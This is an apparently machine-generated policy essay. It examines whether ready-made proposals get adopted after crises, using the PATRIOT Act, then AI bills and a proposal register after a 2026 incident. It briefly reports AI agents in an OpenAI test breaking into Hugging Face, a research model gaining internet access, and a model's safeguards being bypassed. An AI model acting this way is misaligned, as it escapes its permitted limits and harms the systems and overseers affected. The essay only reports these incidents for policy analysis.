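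Each side had a reason to give the account it did. One side named rejected proposals as the source, which are prepared texts. The other named legal principles already in force, which any competent government lawyer could have used even if nobody had prepared anything.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *The USA PATRIOT Act*, the law grew out of a consultation draft from the Department of Justice, which Congress changed and added to substantially. The department circulated that draft on 19 September, eight days after the attacks, so it was not a ready proposal under a strict cut-off at the date of the attacks. A researcher therefore has to check whether each provision had been proposed before then.

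| Provision | Before the attacks | In the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Court orders for tracing communications that apply nationwide | Senators introduced bills in 2000, which did not pass | Adopted and extended to the internet |
| Searches that the owner learns of only later | The Senate passed a clause in a 1999 drug bill, and Congress dropped it in 2000 | Adopted for any federal crime |
| Strict rules for US banks that deal with foreign banks | A House committee approved one bill in 2000. Senator Carl Levin introduced another in August 2001 | Adopted in large part |
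| "Roving" wiretaps, which follow a person from phone to phone, in foreign intelligence cases | Criminal investigators had been able to use them since 1986 | Adopted |
| A looser test for when investigators may use foreign intelligence powers | Officials had long argued over the old test | The department asked for one wording, and Congress wrote a narrower one |
| Expiry in 2005 for many of the surveillance powers | Not in the earlier requests | Added at the insistence of members of Congress |

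The table supports the critics on tracing orders, delayed-notice searches and banking, where Congress adopted measures that had failed before. The roving wiretaps fit the department's description better, because lawyers could adapt a power from criminal law. The expiry dates and the wording on foreign intelligence originated in the negotiations of September and October.

House Judiciary Democratic Staff's *H.R. 3162* (2001), a section-by-section analysis from three days before the signing, helps to separate the administration's requests from Congress's additions because it notes which sections were missing from the administration's proposal. One was a counterterrorism fund for the Justice Department, but Congress had already put money into such a fund after the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995. The note "Not in Administration proposal" therefore helps show who asked for a section in 2001, but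 not whether a text for it already existed.

### Ready ideas that Congress left out

The usual example of an omission is a national identity card. Larry Ellison, the head of Oracle, offered free software for one within two weeks of the attacks, and 70 per cent of Americans favoured a compulsory card in a Pew poll that September. The White House did not take up the idea, and the Act did not create a card.

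This is weaker evidence against preparation than it looks. The idea was old, but Congress had no complete plan for a card ready to vote on, so the idea would probably get grade 2 on the readiness scale. The nearest thing to a ready text was a 1996 provision that set federal standards for state driving licences. Congress repealed it in 1999 but returned to that approach in the REAL ID Act of 2005. Someone who allows four years for adoption and counts common licence standards as a form of identity card could call the idea a success.

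Encryption is a better case. In 1997 the House Intelligence Committee approved a text requiring encryption products sold in the United States to give the authorities access to coded messages. Two days after the September 11 attacks, Senator Judd Gregg called for a law along these lines, but he had dropped the plan by mid-October. The text was at least grade 4, it addressed a problem investigators said they had, and it had a sponsor. But it also had determined opponents in the technology industry, and the administration had not asked for it.

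Congress left a third proposal, for a department of homeland security, out of this law but adopted it in a later one. A national commission had recommended such an agency in early 2001, and Representative Mac Thornberry had introduced a bill that March. President Bush resisted the idea until June 2002, and Congress created the department that November. The proposal had been ready all along, so its readiness can't explain why Congress didn't adopt it sooner.

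The alternative that came closest to adoption was a complete bill, a narrower version of the surveillance measures that the House Judiciary Committee approved 36 to 0 on 3 October after two weeks of negotiation. House leaders replaced it with a text much closer to the Senate's, and the House passed that text on 12 October. Members had two complete texts to choose from, so the leaders' control of the agenda explains the result, not a shortage of drafts.

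### Could officials have written it in time?

In the counterfactual for the Act, the attacks, President Bush and Congress are the same, but the unused bills of the previous years do not exist. Officials still know existing law and want more power to investigate, but they have to draft what they could otherwise have copied.

Congress passed other laws quickly in the same weeks. It approved the use of military force on 14 September, three days after the attacks, in a resolution of about a page. A week later it passed a rescue for the airlines, worth up to $15 billion in aid and loan guarantees, along with a new fund to compensate victims. Nobody had prepared a plan for that fund. These laws were simpler than the PATRIOT Act, but they show that Congress could spend a great deal of money or authorise a war without a text prepared in advance.

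Negotiation and votes also took longer than drafting. The department's draft appeared on day 8, and the president signed the law 37 days later, on day 45. If the lawyers had needed three weeks instead of eight days without the old bills, and no negotiation could begin until they had finished, the law would have come on day 58, 8 November.

Congress could still have passed the powers then. On 19 November the president signed another large security law, which put airport screening under federal control. Letters containing anthrax spores, which reached news organisations and the Senate in September and October, had added to the alarm. They were the kind of further incident that Bundy compared to the next streetcar. A two-week delay would therefore probably not have stopped the surveillance powers from becoming law.

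*The Making of the USA PATRIOT Act I* reports in its abstract that the legal literature describes a law the administration rushed through Congress without the usual procedure. This raises the possible objection that an improvised bill arriving in late October might have met more resistance, because members would have had time to think. However, the Senate's final vote was 98 to 1, so an improvised bill could have lost many of those votes and still passed.

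### The case for an effect, and the case against

The provisions least related to the attacks are the best evidence that preparation mattered. Delayed notice of a search applies to any federal crime, including drug offences. The clause is that broad because the Justice Department had wanted it before the attacks, not because of the need to stop terrorists. Rodrik described similar packaging in Latin America, where governments attached old proposals to urgent ones.

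There is also good evidence that prepared proposals speed up legislation. On 13 September, two days after the attacks, the Senate approved an amendment allowing nationwide tracing orders. One of its sponsors, Senator Jon Kyl, had co-written a bill on the subject the year before. Patrick Leahy, who chaired the Judiciary Committee, complained that senators had hardly had time to read the amendment. They probably would not have voted on those provisions that evening if nobody had already worked on them.

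The banking rules make the strongest case. They were long and technical, and much of their content came from bills that Congress had not passed. Levin had introduced his on 3 August, 39 days before the attacks, so it could easily have been unfinished when they happened. Without it, Congress would probably still have had the House bill of 2000 to work from, but might well have left out some of Levin's additions, such as the ban on American accounts for foreign "shell" banks, which have no physical office anywhere.

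However, the prepared texts had been available in 2000 and had failed without a crisis, which suggests that they were far from enough on their own. In the banking case, Phil Gramm, the Republican who had blocked the House bill as chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, also lost that post in June 2001 when the Democrats took control of the Senate. The written text had not changed, but the attacks and the change of chairman both made the bill easier to pass.

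Most of the surveillance powers would also have been easy to write from scratch. The clause on delayed notice is short, some courts already allowed such searches, and the department's lawyers knew what they wanted. The Senate voted for the tracing powers on 13 September, but they did not become law until the rest of the package did. Having the text ready saved days at a stage that did not determine the date of enactment.

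The Act is therefore weak evidence that having a prepared proposal affects whether a law passes. With nearly 3,000 people dead and almost every senator ready to vote yes, Congress would very probably have passed a surveillance law that autumn without one. The prepared proposal probably sped up passage slightly, perhaps by a week or two. It plausibly shaped the content of the banking rules, but it is doubtful that it shaped most of the rest.

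Even for the banking rules, the important preparation may have been the investigation rather than the drafting. Levin's staff had spent a year investigating how foreign banks moved criminal money through American ones, and had published their findings and recommendations in February 2001. Lawyers could have turned those recommendations into a bill in a few weeks, but that would not have been enough time to repeat the investigation.

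The Justice Department's working files from 11 to 19 September could help test this further. If they show that lawyers copied from the bills of 2000, that should change few minds, since both explanations predict it. A note from those days would be much stronger evidence if it recorded that officials left out a power they wanted because nobody had a text for it or, pointing the other way, that someone wrote an equivalent clause from scratch in an afternoon.

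## Scoring AI proposals written before the incidents of 2026

Much of the uncertainty about the PATRIOT Act comes from trying to work out, years later, which texts officials had in their files. With AI, researchers can instead list the existing proposals before the next crisis, estimate how likely governments are to adopt each one, and score the list afterwards. For the events of 2026, they have only a list of eleven neglected AI policies that an advocate posted on a forum in 2025. It has a date and descriptions but no usable forecasts.

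### What a register would record

Each entry in a proposal register needs enough detail for a stranger to score it without asking the proposal's supporters what they meant. The example below shows how someone might have entered one idea from the 2025 list, a hotline between governments for AI emergencies. The provisions and percentages are invented.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Text | A 2024 article calling for an AI incident hotline, stored in full |
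| Sponsor | Nobody in government |
| Readiness | Grade 2, an outline |
| Central provisions | The United States and China each name an office to answer, agree which incidents to report, and test the line every year |
| Triggering event | An AI incident that meets the register's rule for a crisis |
| Deadlines | One, three and six years after the event |
| Predicted chance of adoption within three years | 15 per cent if the event occurs, 5 per cent over three years without one |

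The entry has two forecasts because a hotline might come about without a crisis. Only one of them gets a score, depending on whether the event occurs. A common method is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier devised for weather forecasts:

score = (*f* − *o*)²

Here *f* is the predicted chance, and *o* is 1 if governments adopt the proposal and 0 if they do not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 15 per cent scores 0.02 if the proposal fails and 0.72 if it succeeds. A supporter who writes 90 per cent to impress donors scores 0.81 if the proposal fails. Over many entries, forecasters do best by writing what they believe. Each proposal should have at least two forecasts, one from its sponsor and one from somebody who doubts that preparation matters.

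The organisation that keeps the list should have no proposals of its own on it, which rules out most AI-policy organisations. A university library could do the job, since the work is mostly dating and storing files. Nobody should be able to edit or delete an old entry. If a sponsor revises a draft, the new version gets its own entry.

Confidential drafts could be included too. An organisation would deposit a sealed copy and publish its hash, a short code that anyone can recompute from the unsealed file to check that not a single letter has changed. The organisation would have to agree to unseal every draft at the deadline, because otherwise it could reveal only the successful ones.

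Scoring will cause disputes, because sponsors will want credit for laws that resemble their drafts. Two scorers should independently compare each law with the proposal's central provisions, and a third should decide if they disagree. All three scores should stay public. If the wording of the entry is ambiguous, the keeper can report the results twice, once with the proposal counted as adopted and once without.

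### Whether the July break-in was a crisis

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity test helped break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to testimony reported in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026).

The break-in killed nobody and its cost is unclear, so under the kind of rule proposed earlier, whether it counts as a crisis would depend on how long it led the front pages.

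Politicians used the language of emergency. One co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act called the situation "a four-alarm fire" (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Liu reports that Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, told senators that recent incidents were "our warning shots". But such statements are part of the response to the event, so they can't help decide whether it was a crisis. The evidence is also mixed. Six weeks after the break-in, Sabin (2026), in *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents*, described Washington as slow to respond.

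A register would work better with two levels of event, incident and crisis. For this trial, the break-in counts as an *incident*, meaning an intrusion by AI agents into another organisation's systems, confirmed by the developer. It becomes a crisis only if its front-page count is high enough.

This choice could weaken either side's case. If Congress passes nothing, defenders of the lying-around thesis can fairly say the event was too small to be much of a test. But if Congress passes a major law in response, they have to treat it as a major change without a listed crisis, which counts against the claim that only a crisis produces major change.

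### Eleven policies without advocates

In the 2025 post, a former employee of the Center for AI Policy, a lobbying group in Washington, argued that AI governance had at least three researchers for every advocate, so nobody wrote good ideas up as bills or contracts and took them to people who could act on them. The post listed eleven of these "orphaned" ideas and described the work each still needed.

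The table grades each proposal's readiness from 1 (a mention) to 5 (an enactable text with a sponsor), and its third column applies the relevance rule. A policy is marked "open" if its status is unclear from press reports.

| Policy | Grade in 2025 | Relevant to the break-in? | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clauses in company charters to share windfall profits | 2 | No | Open |
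| An antitrust waiver so that companies can agree on safety standards | 2 | Perhaps | Open |
| Strict liability, under which companies pay for harm even if they were careful | 2 | Yes | A witness urged a version of it in the Senate |
| Visas for AI researchers | 1 | No | Policy moved the other way in 2025 |
| Compulsory insurance for AI developers | 2 | Yes | Open |
| Federal grants for safety research | 1 | No | Open |
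| A global crisis hotline | 2 | No | The US and China agreed on a channel, with details unsettled |
| Monitoring of large-scale computing | 5, for one bill on chips | No | The bill dates from 2025 |
| A ban on autonomous weapons, or a boycott of their makers | 4 | No | Open |
| Company pledges to follow federal risk standards | 2 | Yes | A House bill would create standards for AI agents |
| Access to AI models for outside researchers | 2 | Yes | A House bill would require outside audits |

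None of the eleven clearly qualifies as adopted. News coverage isn't enough to settle the open cases. A company can amend its bylaws without a press release, for example, so the keeper would have to read the charters. For the antitrust waiver, the keeper would have to check the letters in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it would challenge a plan. On visas, President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new petitions for the main skilled-worker visa in September 2025.

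The adoption rule also needs a small change. A law, treaty or binding order can't be the only test for proposals addressed to companies, such as the profit clause and the pledges. Those would count as adopted if a company put their central provisions in its charter or in a signed commitment.

The low score was predictable because the author chose these policies for their neglect. If each had an independent 5 per cent chance of adoption, the chance that all eleven would fail is 0.95¹¹, or about 57 per cent, so zero would be the most likely score even if the thesis were true. The author also wrote that the field was on track for "essentially zero policy change". A prediction in a register would need a number instead, because "essentially" leaves room to argue about whether the hotline counts.

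A more serious limitation is that nine of the eleven proposals on the list were at grade 1 or 2, so they can't count as ready proposals that were passed over. They help to estimate *p*₀, the adoption rate of unready ideas, but provide almost no evidence about *p*₁, the rate for ready ones.

The grades need checking against documents. The post reported that no country seemed to have written a treaty text on autonomous weapons, but a group of states including Argentina and the Philippines had submitted a draft protocol in 2023, so the table gives this item a 4. The grades are also provisional because anyone who assigns them now already knows what happened in the autumn.

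### The hotline and the treaty

The hotline has come furthest. After a summit in Washington in September, the two governments published nearly matching statements, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes. They agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. (The American version calls the technology "super intelligence", the name Trump prefers.)

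This is not yet adoption under the example entry above, because a hotline with no one assigned to answer it meets none of the three provisions. *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that public statements in mid-November still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

It is also doubtful that the break-in caused the agreement. Trump and Xi Jinping had already agreed in Beijing in May to start official AI talks (Xiao, 2026, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*). The July incident may have led them to add the channel to those talks, but a US–China channel would not have helped with an American company's agents attacking a US-based platform.

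The summit still allows a comparison, because a much more developed text, the annotated treaty on superintelligence described at the start, had been public since 2025. Yet the summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). That week at the United Nations, Trump had repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI (Roll Call, *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). So the leaders took up an outline rather than the full draft. Readiness is a poor explanation for that choice. A phone line is easy to set up and commits nobody to stop anything, whereas the treaty would restrict the technology that both governments are competing to develop.

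### What followed the break-in

Working backwards from the responses identifies measures that were never on the 2025 list. The cut-off is 30 June 2026, before the break-in.

| Response | Date in 2026 | Position in late November | Text before the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | 23 July | In committee | Similar provisions in California bills |
| FRONTIER Act | 23 July | In committee | A discussion draft from June |
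| OpenAI's pauses and new safety rules | August to November | Pauses over, rules announced | Published work on some of the methods |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | 3 September | Introduced | None identified |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | 23 September | Introduced | No full text identified |
| US–China incident channel | 25 September | Agreed in principle | The 2024 article |
| Private lawsuit against OpenAI | 29 September | Pending | Existing state law |
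| California's lawsuit against OpenAI | 16 November | Pending | Existing state law |

None of the four bills appears to have become law by late November. Senators of both parties sent OpenAI questions, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach* (2026). A subcommittee also held a hearing, but neither step counts as adoption.

The FRONTIER Act is the clearest case of a ready proposal. It grew out of a draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June, so its text predates the cut-off by a few weeks. It would require large AI developers to submit to independent audits and report serious incidents. It would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, according to BillTrack50. One co-sponsor cited that week's break-out when the bill was introduced, but the sponsors had been working on it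 before the break-in, so they might well have introduced it that summer anyway.

The bill's text has also kept changing. The June draft would have overridden state AI rules for three years. The bill as introduced would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in certain areas. A summary that Trahan released on 19 November would let states keep stricter laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). If Congress passes that version, someone who listed the override of state law as a central provision in June will have to score it as a failure, while someone who listed audits may be able to claim a success. A register therefore needs to record the bill's provisions as well as its name.

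The AI Kill Switch Act is harder to classify. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in. The bill would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems. The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown, with fines of up to $20 million a day for refusing. Under a strict cut-off, the proposal was not ready before the incident, because the bill itself dates from 23 July.

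Its sponsors probably adapted existing texts, though, rather than writing it from scratch in two days. The bill covers systems that cost over $100 million to train at cloud-computing prices and that earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year, and it allows 15 days for reporting an incident. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, used the same training-cost threshold and required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. A 2025 California law has a $500 million revenue test and a 15-day reporting period. Round numbers could match by chance, but three matches make that less likely.

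The bill's poor fit with the break-in also suggests that it wasn't drafted in response, since someone reacting to the break-in would hardly have left it out. The bill excludes incidents that occur during "structured testing" and covers only systems that a company offers to others. Broadband Breakfast notes that the break-in began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. There may be an innocent reason for the gap, such as not wanting to discourage companies from testing dangerous abilities, and the government would still have to write detailed rules on coverage. But as worded, the bill might fail the relevance rule for the incident that made it famous.

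Export controls on two Anthropic models may also have prompted the bill. The Commerce Department imposed them in June after researchers found a way round one model's safeguards, and Anthropic suspended access for all users. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) mentions this episode alongside the break-in. The department lifted the controls later that month. It already had the powers it used to take two leading models off the market temporarily, so it didn't need a new proposal.

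The Stop Rogue AI Act would give NIST, a federal standards agency, a year to write security standards for AI agents. The standards would be voluntary for most organisations, but the bill would push federal contractors to meet them. The bill is close to one of the orphaned policies, but that policy asked companies to commit to standards NIST had already published. Sabin also describes a bill by Senator Mark Warner under which independent bodies would vet companies that sell AI agents. A keeper would have to search the records of earlier Congresses for matching text before calling either bill improvised.

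Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act 64 days after OpenAI's disclosure, long enough to draft a bill from scratch. It would permanently ban systems that exceed human abilities in most fields, and would pause work on advanced AI until a new federal department had set rules. The pause would apply to systems trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations, according to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. The European Union's AI Act already used that figure to identify the models that face its strictest duties for general-purpose AI. So the bill's text may be new, but with at least one important part borrowed. The bill is unlikely to pass Congress, according to Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*.

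The lawsuits rely on existing law. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology argues that OpenAI broke California's computer-access law, and wants a court to bar the company's agents from entering other people's systems without permission. OpenAI says the suit has no merit. California's own suit, which the Los Angeles Times reported in November, alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of poor safeguards. Counting the use of existing statutes as adoption would make almost any response fit the thesis, even though such statutes are in a sense the most readily available ideas. A register should record these cases separately, as enforcement.

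OpenAI moved faster than Congress. It announced a two-week pause of some training on 18 August, and stopped training and testing its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. The second pause followed a different incident, in which a research model gained limited access to the internet, so it doesn't count toward the score for July. In November the company published *Managing frontier AI risk*. Its new rules include safety cases, which are written arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. Other industries had relied on safety cases for decades, and researchers had proposed them for AI before 2026. OpenAI seems to have adopted an idea that was already in circulation, though it can also drop the idea without a vote.

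### What would count for or against the thesis

Four months is too short to judge the bills. Most of the lobbying issues that Baumgartner and colleagues followed had seen no change even after two years, so both believers and sceptics should have expected no new law by November. Bills that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. By then Democrats will control the House and Lieu will be in its leadership. If the Kill Switch Act passes in 2027, the election will explain it as well as the break-in does.

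What the trial can already do is set out how the result should change people's minds. Suppose a believer in preparation gives ready proposals a 30 per cent chance of adoption within three years and unready ones 5 per cent, while a sceptic gives both 5 per cent. They agree about the unready ideas, so only the ready ones can separate them. With four ready proposals on the register, the results would shift the odds between them as follows:

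no adoptions: 0.7⁴ ÷ 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.29

one adoption: (4 × 0.3 × 0.7³) ÷ (4 × 0.05 × 0.95³) ≈ 2.4

Four failures would cut the odds in the believer's favour to less than a third of what they were, while one success and three failures would more than double them. This generously assumes that the four outcomes are independent. A deadlocked Congress can block all four bills, and if the bills always succeed or fail together, four failures provide no more evidence than one. The odds would then fall only to 0.7 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.74, of what they were. Researchers need more events and more legislatures to learn much.

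The superintelligence ban is the most useful bill for testing the claim that ready proposals are necessary. If Congress passed it, researchers would have good reason to search thoroughly for an earlier draft. The matching thresholds in the Kill Switch Act provide an early test of whether available ideas decide the content, but the bill is still in committee.

Advocates could also use a register to run an experiment. They could take a set of outlines like the orphaned policies, choose some at random, and write full texts only for those. Any later difference in adoption would then come from the drafting or from chance, since powerful backers could not have influenced which ideas got a draft. Eleven policies would be far too few for this. If the true adoption rates were 30 per cent with a full text and 5 per cent without one, the experiment would need about 33 proposals in each group to have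 an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level.

Advocates who start a register now can't use it to score July, because they already know much of what happened. They can use it for the next event, and July shows which questions they should answer first. A believer may later argue that the break-in was not a real crisis, that a bill in committee is real change, or that the agreed channel is the hotline people asked for. A sceptic may argue that a law passed in 2028 came too late to count, or that the channel is not a hotline because it has never carried a call. If the event rule, the provisions and the deadlines are already on file, either of them can offer such arguments only as proposals for scoring the next entry.

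## Deciding how much to invest in ready AI agreements

A proposal register takes years to fill, and AI policy organisations have to set their budgets before then. They can still roughly calculate what a draft agreement is worth. Most of the inputs are unknown, but the calculation prevents one expensive mistake and shows which unknowns matter.

### What a draft is worth

The gain from preparing a draft is

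net gain = *c* × (*p*₁ − *p*₀) × *V* − *K*

where *c* is the chance that a crisis the draft addresses will occur while the draft is still usable. As before, *p*₁ and *p*₀ are the adoption rates of ready proposals and of comparable unready ideas. *V* is what adoption would be worth, and *K* is the cost of preparing the draft. All the numbers below are invented.

Take a 30 per cent chance of a relevant crisis. An advocate who has read that 90 per cent of adopted ideas were ready might treat this as a 90 per cent chance of adoption, and conclude that the draft has a 27 per cent chance (0.30 × 0.90) of becoming law. But the 90 per cent describes the adopted ideas. In the same example, the government adopted only 4.5 per cent of the ready proposals. If it would have adopted 1 per cent of comparable unready ideas anyway, drafting adds

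0.30 × (0.045 − 0.01) = 0.0105

or about one percentage point. The mistaken figure is 26 times too high.

A draft can be worth funding even if it raises the chance of adoption by only about one percentage point. Suppose a funder values adoption at $500 million and can get a good draft for $500,000, enough to pay a few lawyers for a year. The expected gain is then $5.25 million, about ten times the cost, and the draft would pay for itself even if adoption were worth only $48 million. Using the mistaken figure, the expected gain would be $135 million, which would seem to justify a $50 million drafting programme. At the correct figure, that programme would lose about $45 million.

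The next table changes one input at a time from the base case, which has a net gain of $4.75 million.

| Input | Pessimistic value | Net gain | Optimistic value | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a relevant crisis | 10% | $1.25m | 60% | $10m |
| Difference readiness makes | None | −$0.5m | 25 points | $37m |
| Value of adoption | $100m | $0.55m | $2bn | $20.5m |
| Cost of the draft | $2m | $3.25m | $200,000 | $5.05m |

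The answer depends most on how much difference readiness makes, which is the only input here that can turn the gain into a loss. The range for this input is wide because the evidence is poor. Its upper end is the gap that the believer in the trial register expected. Its lower end could be even lower, since unready ideas did slightly better than ready ones in one version of the earlier example.

Someone who thinks an AI agreement could prevent human extinction would value its adoption at vastly more than $2 billion, and that value would dominate the table. This is a reason to spend more in total, but it helps little in choosing between lawyers and lobbyists, because a higher value makes *every* way of getting the agreement adopted more worthwhile.

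### When a ready draft does harm

A government in a hurry may adopt a bad text because it is ready. If a draft has an 80 per cent chance of being worth $500 million and a 20 per cent chance of doing $1 billion of damage, adopting it is worth $200 million on average. If the chance of damage is one in three, the average value is zero. Above that, preparing the draft better does more harm on average, because it makes adoption more likely. Paying critics to find the faults may therefore be a better use of money than writing a second draft. Halving the chance of damage from 20 to 10 per cent would raise the average value to $350 million.

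Drafts also go out of date. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026), an essay from the Institute for Law & AI, gives the example of SB 1047, a vetoed California bill that covered only AI models costing more than $100 million to train. A few months after the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on a system whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million, not counting earlier experiments. The AI Kill Switch Act has the same $100 million threshold as SB 1047. If its drafters took the figure from that bill, having a draft ready helped keep an outdated threshold in use.

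The draft may also suit the wrong crisis. In a comment on *You (yes, you) need a February 2020 checklist for AI policy*, a reader imagines someone releasing a model that anyone can download and that breaks into computer systems by itself. Ransomware attacks then set off a recession, and the public demands a ban on such models. Officials would probably see this as a security problem, and a treaty to prevent superintelligence would be of little use to them. The memo concedes that an organisation will probably guess the wrong crisis, but argues that an imperfect plan is better than none. That holds if the plan takes few resources to prepare and its owners are willing to drop it when it doesn't fit. The memo also warns that a group that acts on a false alarm makes things harder for everyone else in the field.

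Getting a proposal adopted early can be worth less than it seems if it lowers the chance of a later, larger adoption. A comment on *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now* claims that AI safety was fairly neutral politically until the Biden administration began to adopt some of the advocates' proposals, and that this alone created lasting Republican opposition. This is one person's reading, but the administration's plan to require companies to report on their most advanced models did not survive the change of president.

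Waiting for a crisis has its own cost. California and New York have passed laws that make leading AI developers publish their policies on catastrophic risk, and neither state needed an AI disaster first. A change of government is another opening. FAS's *How Policy Entrepreneurs Can Seize the Presidential Transition Opportunity* describes how the Federation of American Scientists worked with more than 100 people on ideas for an incoming administration. The calculation should include such chances. If readiness adds half a percentage point to the odds of adoption in quiet times, the extra gain in the example is

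0.70 × 0.005 × $500 million = $1.75 million

An organisation that keeps its draft in a drawer until disaster strikes gives up this sum, a quarter of the draft's total expected benefit.

### Drafts, or people to carry them

People who see a lack of drafts as the main constraint expect political attention to arrive faster than lawyers can write. *The Milton Friedman Model of Policy Change* advises having a binder of proposals ready, and Chatham House wants states to settle the core of an agreement in advance. The case for drafting early is stronger for AI treaties than it was for the surveillance powers of 2001, because government lawyers could adapt those powers from existing law, but no existing treaty sets out how inspectors should check what another country is running in its data centres.

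*What exactly would an international AI treaty say* disputes the value of such texts, arguing that existing proposals won't determine what a real treaty contains. Nearly all treaties in which a party gives something up start with a shared goal, it argues, and negotiators work out the details afterwards. Leicht makes a related point in *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, using the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. The great powers kept racing to build warships for years after the First World War, despite the cost, and stopped when Britain could no longer afford the race and the United States had little need for more ships. A treaty drafted in 1919 would probably have had to wait for the same changes.

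The case for drafting agreements in advance would be stronger if negotiators' papers showed that governments gave up measures they wanted because nobody had worked out the text or the inspections. It would also be stronger if ready proposals did better than outlines with the same backing. If more cases turn up like SURE, the European loan scheme that officials wrote in a few weeks, less effort should go into drafting.

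The head of CeSIA, a French organisation that briefs governments on AI risk, argued in 2026 that the current bottleneck is political will, not research. On this view, governments in a crisis pick up plans that already have champions and come from people whom decision-makers trust. Without that groundwork, governments adopt worse ideas by default. Roughly 100 to 1,000 people need to be convinced, and many have never had a conversation about humans losing control of AI. Of 97 meetings on AI that senior European Commission officials held in 2023, 84 were with industry and 12 with civil society. American AI governance has about 3.6 researchers for every advocate, and CeSIA's head would like at least as many advocates as researchers, or perhaps three times as many.

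CeSIA does this kind of work, as its head acknowledges, so it could gain funding if the argument is accepted. Most of the evidence for the argument concerns the attention politicians give to AI rather than the policies they adopt. One employee of the campaign group ControlAI persuaded a cross-party group of Canadian MPs to sign a statement on superintelligence, and parliamentary hearings followed. About 40 members of the US Congress have now spoken publicly about AI that matches human abilities or escapes control, up from a handful in early 2023. CeSIA's head reports that the number doubles roughly every five and a half months. If the handful was five, though, the number has doubled three times in some 40 months, or about once every 13 months.

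Persuasion is also slow. CeSIA's head cites research in which ten-minute doorstep conversations, one of the best methods tested, moved people's attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations, and concludes that advocates must repeat themselves. That may be right, but it means winning each champion takes more work.

A bill on synthetic DNA shows the limits of both drafting and advocacy. It would require companies to screen orders so that nobody could buy the DNA needed to make a dangerous virus. *On using crises to shift political will for AI*, a post written after the Hugging Face break-in, says the idea has almost unanimous support, including from the industry, and has been advocated for decades. Yet the bill had been in committee for more than seven months without progress. Another draft wouldn't help, and more supporters probably wouldn't either. According to the post, other bills seem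 more urgent to Congress because nobody has yet felt the harm.

Advocates could test their own work fairly cheaply. A group that plans to brief 200 congressional offices could do so in random order. If an incident occurred halfway through, the group could compare the shares of briefed and unbriefed members who backed a relevant bill. Clearly higher support among briefed members would justify moving money from drafting to briefings. If there were no difference, money should move from briefings to drafting.

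### Being heard when the window opens

In *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, gabsherm accepts that good proposals exist but argues that "positioning is what is missing", and asks how researchers and advocates can get them considered once a crisis begins. The paper suggests modest remedies: a proposal short enough to start negotiations from, early circulation to the staff who will write the law, and a clear account of the problem before industry supplies its own. Industry is already well placed to do so, with more than 3,500 registered federal lobbyists working on AI.

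AI companies can also draft agreements in advance, and being ready is less of an advantage if everyone is. But a group without a draft may leave a rival's proposal unopposed, so a draft could be worth having just to block a worse one.

The essay's best evidence is an implementation rate, which is rare in this debate. The Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which was behind the 2022 law on cyber incidents, made more than 80 recommendations, and the government implemented roughly 80 per cent of them over the following five years. That is far above 4.5 per cent. But Congress had created the commission, and sitting members led it, so its proposals had influential supporters from the start. "Implemented" may also be a looser standard than the adoption rule used for a register. And both houses had passed about two dozen of the recommendations in the annual defence bill days before the SolarWinds hack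 became public in December 2020, which suggests that well-placed insiders can get proposals adopted without a crisis.

Advocates outside government have much less evidence to rely on. The checklist memo reports that some people found this kind of planning very helpful when they responded to the Hugging Face break-in. They may well have worked faster, but that doesn't show that officials did anything differently.

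After the next incident, researchers could compare the first bills and news reports with the summaries that groups had circulated beforehand. Communication would deserve a larger share of effort if officials adopted a group's account of the problem and its remedy more often when the group had circulated a summary than when it had only a long report. It would deserve less if staff knew the proposal and trusted its source but their leaders chose another text, as happened to the House Judiciary Committee's surveillance bill in 2001.

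### Building the government's ability to act

Winter and Bullock would put the effort into government itself. They want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now and build the capacity to regulate well later: reports from AI companies, whistleblower protection, model testing, better security at the laboratories and, above all, expert staff. They also recommend if-then rules, which take effect only when a stated trigger occurs. They think a treaty banning advanced AI development is a bad idea and has no realistic chance of becoming law soon, so they disagree with the treaty's drafters about the goal as well as the method.

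Capacity does well in the calculation partly because a skilled agency would be useful in almost any AI crisis, whereas a draft suits only some. Its staff could also spot a bad draft before ministers adopt it, which raises the average value of the government's response. The export controls of June 2026 somewhat support this view, since the Commerce Department acted with powers it already had.

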